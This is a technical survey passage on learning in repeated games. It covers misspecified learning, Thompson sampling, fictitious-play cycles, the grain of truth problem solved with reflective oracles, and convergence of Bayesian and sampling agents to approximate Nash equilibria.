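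Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the concept to players whose hypotheses are all wrong. If players use the strategies σ, they measure how badly a player's hypothesis θ fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) E[log Q(y | x)/Q_θ(y | x)]

Here σ(x) is the probability that the player takes action x, Q is the true distribution of what it then observes, and Q_θ is the distribution that θ predicts. Actions that the player never takes do not affect K. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player puts all its weight on the hypotheses with the smallest K and plays optimally given those beliefs. If the truth is always among the hypotheses, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the data also determine what every action would lead to, it is a Nash equilibrium.

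In one of their examples, a seller can charge 2, which sells 34 units on average and earns 68, or 10, which sells 2 units on average and earns 20. It believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges. If the seller always charged 2, the best-fitting line would make 10 look better, and if it always charged 10, every best-fitting line would make 2 look better. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and believes that a is 40 and b is 10/3, so both prices appear to earn 66.7 on average.

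Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They assume that players believe the environment is stationary, and that each player maximises the current round's expected payoff, averaged over the whole posterior and subject to small random changes in payoffs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Thompson sampling or behaviour that fails to converge.

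Dai and colleagues show that both outcomes of the self-confirming regime are Berk–Nash equilibria, so Thompson sampling selects between them at random. The self-defeating regime instead produces a lasting distribution of beliefs. With true means (0.4, 0), this regime still has a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the agent plays action 1 with probability 5/6 and gives each model a weight of 1/2. A Thompson sampling agent plays action 1 with the same frequency in the long run, but its beliefs never settle at those weights.

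### When the opponent is learning too

No theorem extends these regimes to two players who both use Thompson sampling. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) points out that several existing models of misspecified learning with more than one player leave out uncertainty about the others' behaviour. The players either see that behaviour or believe they can infer it. The following calculations are therefore inferences from small examples rather than published results.

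Suppose each player considers only two hypotheses: the other player chooses heads (or left) either 80% or 20% of the time. The hypotheses start with equal weight, and each such choice by the other player multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by 4.

If the players are two drivers who must choose the same side of the road, then once both have chosen left a few times, each expects the other to choose left and so keeps choosing it. In the long run, each believes that the other picks left 80% of the time, although the other always does. The belief is wrong but leads to the right action, so the outcome is both a Berk–Nash and a Nash equilibrium. In the blindfolded game of Chen and colleagues, a wrong model can also lead to equilibrium.

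In matching pennies, the feedback resembles the self-defeating regime. If player 1 mostly shows heads, player 2 learns to show tails, which is evidence against the hypothesis that made player 1 show heads. But this evidence arrives only after player 2 has learned. If player 1 has seen 50 more heads than tails by then, it needs to see about 50 more tails than heads before it switches to tails. This delay makes the players' beliefs cycle instead of returning to the middle.

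Randomness makes the cycle grow, as it does with the uniform priors in Ortega and Braun's version. After 10,000 rounds, the difference between heads and tails swings up to about 140 in either direction, so each player would show the same side about 280 times in a row before switching. Unlike a single agent's beliefs, the players' beliefs therefore do not approach a fixed distribution.

### Shapley's cycle

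In matching pennies, at least the long-run frequencies approach equilibrium, but they need not in Shapley's game. One version of that game is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time and earns 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players use fictitious play, so each best-responds to the other's past frequencies. If player 1 is playing paper against rock, player 2 eventually switches to scissors, then player 1 switches to rock, player 2 to paper, and so on through the six pairs of actions that are not ties. A player switches only when new observations outweigh the old ones, so the runs get longer. In this version of rock-paper-scissors, each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before. The latest run always makes up about a third of the whole history, and each action's frequency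 keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

*Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) confirmed in simulations that the runs grow exponentially, and proposed random starting strategies as a remedy. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) found no sign of convergence in 10,000 rounds from an asymmetric start. Small disturbances do not seem to make play converge. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), play that starts near the equilibrium spirals away from it into the cycle, and later work found the cycle surprisingly robust. The same paper describes a three-player game by Jordan, with two actions per player, that also has a six-step cycle.

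Thompson sampling probably would not stop the cycle in Shapley's game, though there seems to be no published test. Suppose each player samples the other's action frequencies from a posterior based on all past rounds. After 10,000 rounds, a sampled frequency differs from the observed one by about half a percentage point, tiny compared with a swing from 13% to 59%. The samplers would then behave almost exactly like players using fictitious play, except near the moments when they switch actions.

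Randomness that does not fade might have a larger effect. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* reports a convergence result for a randomised form of fictitious play, but the result covers only games with two actions per player, so it does not apply to Shapley's game.

### What low regret guarantees

Even when play cycles, if every player has low average regret, the frequencies of their action combinations approximate a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player could earn more on average by always playing one fixed action while the others behaved as before. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, the players' actions can be correlated.

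A player's average regret is the most it could have gained per round by always playing one fixed action. If this regret goes to zero for every player, the frequencies with which they have played each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Terenin and Negrea note that researchers compute such equilibria by letting no-regret algorithms play each other.

How much this guarantees depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player who sometimes cooperates would earn more by always defecting. In Shapley's game, one such equilibrium gives equal probability to the six pairs of actions that are not ties. Each player then earns 1/2 on average, compared with 1/3 from switching to any fixed action or from the Nash equilibrium. The guarantee covers only the record of past play, so the players' current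 strategies can keep changing.

Some forms of Thompson sampling have low enough regret to qualify. Terenin and Negrea's version qualifies if the player knows the number of rounds and sees what every action would have earned. Lewi and colleagues extend their result on predicting bits to errors with unequal penalties. The agent predicts a one when its sampled frequency is above a threshold q, and its regret over T rounds is at most of order √(q(1 − q)T) on every sequence.

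This extension covers any game with two actions per player in which the agent knows its own payoffs and sees the other's actions, although Lewi and colleagues do not discuss games. Suppose a driver earns 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right and 0 otherwise. Left is the best response when the other driver chooses it more than a third of the time, so q = 1/3. If one action is always better, the agent plays it. Two such samplers therefore approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria in every game of this size, even though each wrongly assumes the other's strategy is fixed.

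The prior matters, however. Lewi and colleagues' agent starts with a uniform prior over all frequencies. An agent in matching pennies that considers only two frequencies of heads, 80% and 20%, does much worse against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails. After each head from the opponent, the agent shows heads with probability 0.8, but the opponent then shows tails. In the other rounds, the agent chooses heads or tails with equal probability. It loses 0.3 per round on average, while any fixed action would average 0, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

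Thompson sampling agents that see only their own payoffs have no such guarantee either. If two of them settle into cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma after a chance run of matching choices, each has a regret of 2 per round against always defecting while they cooperate.

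## Finding a set of hypotheses that contains the other agents

The players in the previous section had only wrong hypotheses about each other. To fix this, each player needs a set of hypotheses large enough to include whatever the other player does. Since a learner's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the other player, the set must also include the strategies that players adopt because of those beliefs. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the others actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that set. Economists first posed the problem for Bayes-optimal players, so this section is mostly about such players.

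### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Each hypothesis is a strategy that specifies how the other player reacts to every possible history. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior has a grain of truth and every player maximises its expected discounted payoff, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, however small ε is.

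The first step is to show that the players learn to predict each other. Suppose player 1 gives a prior weight of w to player 2's true strategy. Player 1 then assigns every history at least w times its true probability, so player 1's expected prediction errors, measured by relative entropy and summed over all rounds, are at most log(1/w). For w = 0.001 the total is at most 6.9, however long the game lasts, so the errors go to zero. The same argument worked for a sampler facing a fixed opponent but failed when the opponent was learning. It works here because the true hypothesis is player 2's entire learning rule, which stays the same even as player 2's behaviour changes.

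The players learn to predict only what actually happens, which is why the theorem is about play that resembles an equilibrium. For example, the previous section described a player who always defects, although its opponent would copy any cooperation. That player may keep defecting even with a grain of truth. Suppose it assigns a probability of 5% to the opponent's true strategy and 95% to the opponent always defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, always defecting earns a total of 10. Cooperating first to test the opponent earns at most 27 if the opponent copies and at most 9 if it doesn't, so at most 9.9 on average. A Bayes-optimal player therefore never tests its opponent, and both players defect forever, as they would in the equilibrium of permanent mutual defection.

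### Trigger strategies in the prisoner's dilemma

A small set of strategies can solve the grain of truth problem for one game. In an example that goes back to Kalai and Lehrer, all but one of the strategies cooperate until a set date and then defect forever, or start defecting earlier, in the round after either player first defects. The remaining strategy has no date and defects forever only after a defection.

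Suppose both players have cooperated for eight rounds. Player 1 gives weight q to the strategy that starts defecting in round 10 and almost all the remaining weight to the strategy with no date. With the same payoffs and discount factor as before, its options are:

| Player 1's plan | Expected total from round 9 |
|---|---|
| Defect from round 9 | 14 |
| Defect from round 10 | 15.6 − 3.6q |
| Cooperate until the other defects | 30 − 18.9q |

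Player 1 should keep cooperating if q is below about 0.85 and defect from round 9 if q is higher. Both plans are in the set. The set contains a best plan for every prior over it, because the other player will defect forever after a defection, so player 1 only has to decide when to defect first. If each player gives some weight to every date of first defection, both priors have a grain of truth. Depending on those priors, the players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

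Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the set loses this property if tit-for-tat is added. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the best response to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, and that strategy is not in the set. Adding it would not be enough, because the larger set would need to contain a best response to every mixture of beliefs about its members.

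### Why computer programs are not enough

The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for a prior to give each strategy positive weight. The set of strategies that a computer program can carry out is more promising. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give positive weight to all of them, with more weight on shorter ones.

The difficulty is that a program can compute a prediction of its own next action and then take a different one. Suppose player 1's beliefs in matching pennies come from a program that calculates the probability of player 2's next action. Player 2 runs the same program every round and plays whichever action has the lower predicted probability. Player 2's strategy is itself a program. If player 1's prior gives it a weight of 1/1,000, player 1's beliefs must give the actual history a probability of at least 1/1,000. But each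 of player 2's actions had a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the history after ten rounds is at most 1/1,024, which contradicts that lower bound.

A prior that covers all computable strategies cannot be computable. A player who best-responds to such a prior will generally have an uncomputable strategy, which the other player's prior does not cover. Simulation does not help, because two programs that try to simulate each other never finish.

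Giving the programs access to a more powerful device does not solve the problem if the device always gives the same answer to the same question. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the best predictor of programs that use such a device needs an even more powerful device.

### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around this problem using a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves, and it is allowed to answer at random. The programs can also toss coins, so their output may be random. Each question is whether a program T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than a threshold p.

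| True probability that T outputs 1 | Permitted answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always yes |
| Below p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, with any probabilities |

The table assumes that T always finishes. Suppose instead that T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The version of the oracle in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) picks a cut-off between 0.3 and 0.5, then answers yes for thresholds below it and no for thresholds above it. In effect, this divides the missing probability of 0.2 between the two outputs, so that every program's output probabilities add up to 1.

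A program could be designed to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| How often the oracle answers yes | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Is this permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | No, the answer should always be no |
| 30% of the time | 0.7 | No, the answer should always be yes |
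| 50% of the time | 0.5 | Yes |
| Never | 1 | No, the answer should always be yes |

The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program's output probability is then exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle may randomise. With a threshold of 0.6, the oracle would have to answer yes 40% of the time.

A single oracle can be consistent about all programs at once. The proof starts from any guess at the oracle's answers. The guess determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers are permitted. A reflective oracle is a guess that is among the answers it permits. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees that there is such a guess.

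No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that converge to it, though without a bound on their error at any stage. At stage k, their algorithm considers only the first k queries and runs each program for k steps. It rejects any set of answers that contradicts the outputs produced so far and refines the sets that remain.

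### Predicting another player without simulating it

With a reflective oracle, a program can estimate what another program will do without running it. It first queries the oracle on whether the other program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then uses 1/4 or 3/4 as the next threshold, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries determine the probability to within about 0.001. Two players can therefore estimate each other's strategies without simulating each other endlessly.

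The oracle also helps a player choose its best action. Suppose heads has a value of 0.6 and tails a value of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + 0.6 − 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes, so the player chooses heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, in which case the player randomises between the two actions.

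Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program can estimate a player's environment with the oracle's help, another program with the same oracle can play a best response to that environment. They also show that every game with computable rules has a Nash equilibrium in strategies that these programs can carry out. For example, in matching pennies, two players who know each other's programs must each choose heads or tails with equal probability, because no other answers from the oracle would be consistent.

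### A prior that belongs to its own set

The set that solves the grain of truth problem contains every strategy that a program can carry out with access to one particular reflective oracle. It includes all ordinary computable strategies. Wyeth and colleagues proved that it also contains a strategy ζ that can serve as a prior over the whole set. For every strategy π in the set, there is a positive weight w such that, for any sequence of actions,

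ζ(actions) ≥ w × π(actions)

where both probabilities take the other players' moves as given. A strategy with this property is called a dominant mixture. ("Dominant" here has nothing to do with payoffs.)

If the prior weights are computable and add up to one, ζ can simply be the weighted average of all the strategies. Priors that favour short programs are harder to handle, because a program can approximate their weights only from below and the total may be less than one. Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a program whose completed output probabilities are ζ. After a history h, it outputs action a with probability

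Σ_π w(π) [π(h)/ζ(h)] π(a | h)

The formula contains ζ, so the program needs its own past predictions. It gets them from the oracle by binary search, without simulating itself. The oracle then assigns any missing probability.

In a small example with two strategies, "always heads" has a prior weight of 0.5 and "always tails" has a prior weight of 0.3. In the first round, the program outputs heads with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.3, and the oracle has to assign the remaining 0.2. If it splits this equally, ζ gives heads a probability of 0.6. After a head, the program outputs heads with probability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and the oracle can only add to this. Two heads in a row therefore have a probability of at least 0.6 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.5. Any longer run of heads also has a probability of at least 0.5, the prior weight of "always heads".

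The set now contains the strategy of the player who defied every prediction in matching pennies. This player asks the oracle whether ζ gives heads a probability above 1/2, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Suppose the strategy's weight is again 1/1,000. The total expected prediction error is then at most 6.9, and each round in which the player defies the prediction adds at least 0.69, so this can happen in fewer than ten rounds on average. In every other round, ζ must give heads a probability of exactly 1/2, and the player's move depends on the oracle's random answer.

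### Convergence in known repeated games

In the rest of the proof, each player uses ζ as its belief about every other player and plays a best response that is computable with the oracle. This best response is in the set, so the other players' beliefs give it positive weight. Every player's prior therefore has a grain of truth, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any repeated game with computable payoffs, play resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium from some time onward with probability one.

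In matching pennies, players who care very little about the future will eventually show heads with probability close to one half in every round. This is stronger than the result for the two samplers who assumed fixed frequencies, whose long-run averages approached one half while the probabilities they used kept swinging. It is also surprising, because a Bayes-optimal player never needs to randomise. Here the players must choose best responses from within the set, and the oracle may randomise between equally good actions.

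The theorem gives no rate of convergence and does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. It also assumes that they know their payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for games the players do not know, because a Bayes-optimal player may never explore enough to learn them.

The 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein suggested that reflective oracles could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, the paper concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games, so it neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the necessary set of strategies. They also correct its claim that all players must know that the others are Bayesian. Each player need only believe that the others' strategies are in the set. Their oracle handles any finite number of actions directly, while the 2016 definition covers only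 two outputs.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

Two well-known results seem to rule out such a theorem. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, in certain repeated games, no set of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once. The games are those in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which committing to a single action guarantees a player less than it could get by best-responding to even the most hostile opponent. In matching pennies, these two amounts are −1 and 0. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the conditions as follows:

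- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the set.
- **Purity:** for every randomising strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an ε-best response in the set.

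The oracle-computable strategies satisfy every condition except purity. Ordinary computer programs satisfy purity when there are two actions. A program can estimate a randomising strategy's probabilities to within 0.1 and always take the action with the higher estimate, which has a true probability of at least 0.4. This procedure may not be deterministic with a reflective oracle, because the oracle can answer at random when a threshold equals the true probability.

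Wyeth and colleagues prove that purity fails by numbering all the programs and defining a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what program t will do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program in the list differs from this strategy in at least one round, so none of them can be its deterministic counterpart. The strategy is also in the list, so in the round that matches its own number it has to do the opposite of what it will do, and the only consistent solution is to toss a coin.

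Kang (2026) reports in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that Norman found a different way around Nachbar's result in 2022. Norman's players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes. This approach fails for MM* games, in which every player's minmax payoff is higher than the most it can get by committing to a single action when the others best-respond to it. Matching pennies is an MM* game because a player who commits to heads or tails gets −1, while its minmax payoff is 0. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because both payoffs are 1.

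Kang excludes MM* games and proves that players who sample from their posterior, as Thompson sampling agents do, eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium. Kang applies this result to language models. However, the proof assumes that each agent's prior has a grain of truth, so it does not explain how independently built agents would come to have such priors.

### Foster and Young's impossibility result

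Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, start from a game such as matching pennies and add a small random amount to each payoff. Each amount comes from a continuous distribution, stays fixed throughout the game and is known only to the player who receives the payoff. They show that in some games of this kind, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever the players' priors and learning rules.

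Their argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round. If player 1 is certain to show heads and player 2 predicts this, player 2 will show tails. If player 1 predicts that, it will not show heads. Both predictions can therefore be accurate only if at least one player randomises. But a perfectly rational player randomises only when its actions have the same expected payoff. Suppose player 1 gets 1 + ω for matching heads, while its other payoffs are still 1 or −1. If it predicts that player 2 will show heads with probability 0.49, its two actions are equally good only if ω is exactly 4/49. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, and each leads to one prediction. The probability that a randomly drawn ω makes the two actions equally good under any of these predictions is zero. Foster and Young extend the result to players who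 care about the future.

A draft of the paper describes the predictions as wrong in almost every round, but the abstract of the published version says only that they are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

Foster and Young's result does not rule out the construction with reflective oracles, because that construction requires computable payoffs. The result holds for almost every draw of the payoffs from a continuous distribution, and such a distribution gives the computable numbers a total probability of zero because there are only countably many of them. Wyeth and colleagues also argue that the oracle has enough freedom in completing the programs' output probabilities to make two actions exactly equal in value.

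This exception is narrow because it relies on exact ties between actions. Foster and Young's argument also relies on exactness, since it assumes that players never choose an action even slightly worse than the best one. It does not apply to players who accept ε-best responses and so can randomise between actions of only approximately equal value.

### Who chooses the oracle?

A more practical objection is that all the players must use the same reflective oracle, and many exist. Suppose two drivers must choose the same side of the road. Each driver's program queries the oracle about whether the other driver will choose left with probability greater than 1/2, and chooses left if the oracle answers yes. An oracle can always answer yes to both drivers, so that both choose left, or always answer no, so that both choose right. It can also answer each driver yes or no with equal probability. All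 three sets of answers are consistent, so drivers who consult different oracles may choose different sides.

A reflective oracle contains answers of this kind for every game with computable rules. It therefore selects an equilibrium in advance, but a large part of the problem is explaining how players come to agree on one. This objection is strongest for players who know each other's programs. It is weaker for the learning theorem, where players start with a broad prior and may be far from equilibrium at first. But their beliefs and best responses still depend on one set of answers that is already consistent for all of them.

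Players with different oracles may also lack a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle can assign any output probabilities to a program that never halts, so every strategy is computable with some reflective oracle. One player's strategy may therefore not be computable with another player's oracle. The two drivers could still recover from a bad start, because all of these priors include the ordinary computable strategy of always choosing left. The priors are not guaranteed to include more complicated strategies. Real agents would have to replace the oracle with a computable approximation, and independently built agents would probably use different approximations.

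Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people. They think it is more reasonable when an agent uses the same oracle to predict itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They leave open whether the grain of truth problem can be solved without reflective oracles.

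### Partial predictions and self-prediction

One alternative is to let hypotheses describe only part of what another agent does. Vanessa Kosoy formalised such hypotheses as incomplete models. For example, a model might predict that the opponent always cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation, but predict nothing about other situations. An agent could use this model even if the rest of the opponent's strategy were too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe.

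Kusum shows that a dominant predictor based on a reflective oracle learns partial rules of this kind. The rule must be computable, but the rest of the data can come from any source. A longer rule may take longer to learn. Each extra bit in its description adds at most about 35 to the bound on the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1. Ordinary Solomonoff induction, which uses a prior over computer programs without an oracle, can fail to learn even the rule that every second bit repeats the one before it.

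This result could make a shared oracle less important, since a player could learn regular features of an opponent whose full strategy lies outside its set of hypotheses. But it covers only prediction, and does not show how a player should act when its model does not specify some of the opponent's behaviour, or whether such players would reach an equilibrium.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) keeps reflective oracles, but each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent also predicts its own actions. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do, whereas under the Bayesian control rule an agent's own actions are never evidence.

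Suppose an agent in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma believes that the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability m. It expects to earn 3m by cooperating and 5 − 4m by defecting, so it cooperates if m is above 5/7. Two identical copies could therefore cooperate, although mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents of this kind converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if they have a grain of truth. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its own behaviour relates to that of others.

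## Convergence to approximate equilibrium in unknown environments

The Bayes-optimal players in the previous section knew their payoffs and saw each other's actions. Here, a player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, and may not know that other players exist. Each of its hypotheses is a complete environment, and its prior covers every environment that a program with access to one reflective oracle can produce. In this setting, a Bayes-optimal player can fail forever even if its prior includes the true environment. If the players use a suitable form of Thompson sampling, the probability that they are all playing approximate best responses goes to one.

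Rewards in this section lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is its discounted average reward per round, so it also lies between 0 and 1.

### A prior that prevents exploration

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of two Bayes-optimal players in matching pennies, where the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. This is far from an equilibrium, because player 1 would win every round by always showing heads, and player 2 would win every round by showing the opposite of each coin in player 1's predictable sequence.

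Their priors keep them from trying. Suppose γ is 0.9 and player 2 considers two hypotheses. Under the true one, with weight 0.2, player 1 repeats its sequence whatever player 2 does. Under the other, with weight 0.8, player 1 does the same until player 2 first shows tails, and player 2 gets 0 from then on.

| Player 2's plan | Value under the true hypothesis | Value under the other hypothesis | Expected value |
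|---|---|---|---|
| Keep showing heads | at least 0.30 | at least 0.30 | at least 0.30 |
| Show tails now | at most 1 | 0 | at most 0.20 |

Player 2 therefore keeps showing heads. As long as it does, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so their weights never change. A similar prior keeps player 1 playing its sequence.

Leike proves that such a prior exists for every computable deterministic policy. A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior follows the policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a chosen level (0.2 in the example). The prior still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so a grain of truth does not prevent the failure.

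The failure depends on the players not knowing the game. If Player 2 knew that it was playing matching pennies, it would know that tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, and it would have no reason to accept winning only a third of them. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein conclude that no meaningful convergence result is possible for Bayes-optimal agents in unknown games without further assumptions about their priors.

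Less extreme priors also fail in some environments. According to Leike, Laurent Orseau proved that if the class contains all computable environments, every Bayes-optimal agent fails to learn to act optimally in at least one of them. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 per round, while trying the alternative has so far meant a long stretch without reward. At some point the agent decides that further attempts are not worth the reward it gives up, and it never tries the alternative again. The class also contains an environment that is identical up to that point but in which the alternative then starts to give a reward of 1 per round. There, the agent loses 1/2 per round forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

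A Thompson sampling agent with player 2's prior would escape quickly. On each draw, it has a 0.2 chance of sampling the true hypothesis and acting on it, so it needs five draws on average. The first time it shows tails and wins, it learns that the other hypothesis is false.

### Following each sample for one effective horizon

Leike and colleagues studied an agent that repeats three steps:

1. It draws an environment from its posterior.
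2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. It updates its posterior on everything it has seen.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of rounds after which the remaining rounds carry at most a fraction ε of the total discounted weight. With geometric discounting, the rounds after the first k carry a fraction γ^k, so the horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up.

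| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 22 rounds | 44 rounds | 66 rounds |
| γ = 0.99 | 230 rounds | 459 rounds | 688 rounds |

The agent lowers ε towards zero over time, so it follows each sample for longer and longer.

Ortega and Braun's agent redrew its hypothesis in every round, which made it slow to complete a run of ten identical actions. The same problem limits exploration in general. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.05 per round if it stays where it is. It can also walk down a corridor for 22 rounds without reward. If the door at the end is open, it then receives 1 in every round. If it turns back, it has to start again. Walking to an open door is better than staying, because 0.9²² is about 0.098, which is more than 0.05. If the agent believes the door is open with probability 1/2 and commits to each sample for 22 rounds, half of its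 draws will take it all the way. If it redraws in every round, it needs 22 favourable draws in a row, which has a probability of about one in four million.

The agent never has to commit for much longer than the rewards justify. If the corridor took 29 rounds, even a door that was certainly open would be worth only 0.047, less than staying put. But a 28-round corridor would still be worth walking, and a 22-round commitment is too short to cross it, so ε has to fall for the agent to eventually find even small improvements.

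The agent also has to keep checking, because the door might open later. Leike shows that an agent that stops doing exploration that lasts a whole horizon will be suboptimal in some environment of this kind.

### Why the sampler becomes nearly optimal

A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if, in every environment of the class, the expected gap between the optimal value and the policy's value goes to zero. Both values count only rewards from the current round onward, given the history so far. Leike and colleagues proved that their sampler has this property in any countable class that contains the true environment, without needing the stronger conditions of Ortega and Braun's theorem, such as a finite set of hypotheses.

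Leike gives an intuitive argument that divides the hypotheses into three groups:

- **Good enough.** The optimal policy for the hypothesis is also nearly optimal in the true environment.
- **Too optimistic.** The hypothesis predicts more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent follows its policy, the rewards are disappointing and the hypothesis loses weight.
- **Too pessimistic.** The hypothesis predicts less reward than the agent could get. Following its policy may reveal nothing, but when the agent draws a hypothesis from the first group instead, it earns more than the pessimistic hypothesis allows.

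The true hypothesis belongs to the first group and its posterior weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps sampling hypotheses from that group. Player 2's false hypothesis in matching pennies was pessimistic, and a Bayes-optimal agent may never test a hypothesis of that kind.

This argument is easy to make precise when environments are deterministic. With random rewards, a disappointing result may just be bad luck, so the proof instead starts from the fact that the posterior weights converge over time. The hypotheses that keep substantial weight must then make increasingly similar predictions about what will happen under the agent's actual behavior.

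But the agent's actual behaviour is a mixture of the optimal policies for all these hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses each keep a weight of at least 0.2. The part of the future that matters can span two draws, so the agent has a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of following the first hypothesis's policy throughout. If the two hypotheses gave probabilities that differed by 0.5 for some event under that policy, their predictions for the agent's actual behaviour would differ by at least 0.02. So if their predictions agree for the mixture, they must also agree for each policy in it. A Bayes-optimal agent follows only one policy, so its hypotheses can continue to give different predictions for all the others.

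Let μ be the true environment, ρ the sampled one, and π_μ and π_ρ their optimal policies. Once the two environments agree to within 3β about the value of both policies,

V_μ(π_μ) < V_ρ(π_μ) + 3β ≤ V_ρ(π_ρ) + 3β < V_μ(π_ρ) + 6β

The middle step holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. The agent's policy is therefore within 6β of optimal in the true environment, and the proof shows that the probability of this approaches one for any positive β.

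Optimality in mean allows the agent to make substantial mistakes infinitely often, provided they become rare. In one of Leike's examples, the agent keeps checking whether a better reward has become available, although it never does. With γ = 0.9, its shortfall in the middle of each check is at least 0.045. With probability one, the agent checks infinitely many times, but the probability that it is checking at any given time goes to zero as time passes. Leike expects that redrawing in every round could remove this flaw under strong assumptions about discounting, but calls it very inefficient in practice.

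### From one agent to several

A player's subjective environment is everything it faces, including the other players. In matching pennies, player 1's subjective environment takes player 1's coin, generates player 2's coin from player 2's strategy, and returns a reward. If player 2 is learning, its learning algorithm is part of this environment, so the environment may depend on the whole history of play.

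To extend the single-agent result to games, Leike proved that each sampler's subjective environment belongs to the class covered by its prior. If a program can carry out the game and the other players' strategies with the oracle's help, another program can combine them into one environment. A program with the oracle can also carry out the sampler's own strategy, because the oracle makes it possible to compute the posterior and the optimal policy for each hypothesis. The samplers can therefore be part of each other's environments, and every player's prior has a grain of truth.

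The theorem for a single agent then applies to each player separately. Each player's expected shortfall from the best response goes to zero. The shortfall is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives

P(shortfall ≥ ε) ≤ (expected shortfall) / ε

Suppose the expected shortfall of each of two players has fallen to 0.001. Each player then has at most a 2% chance of being 0.05 or more below its best response, so the chance that at least one of them is that far below is at most 4%. Their strategies therefore form a 0.05-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 96%. For any ε > 0 and any finite number of players, the probability of an ε-Nash equilibrium approaches one as the expected shortfalls go to zero.

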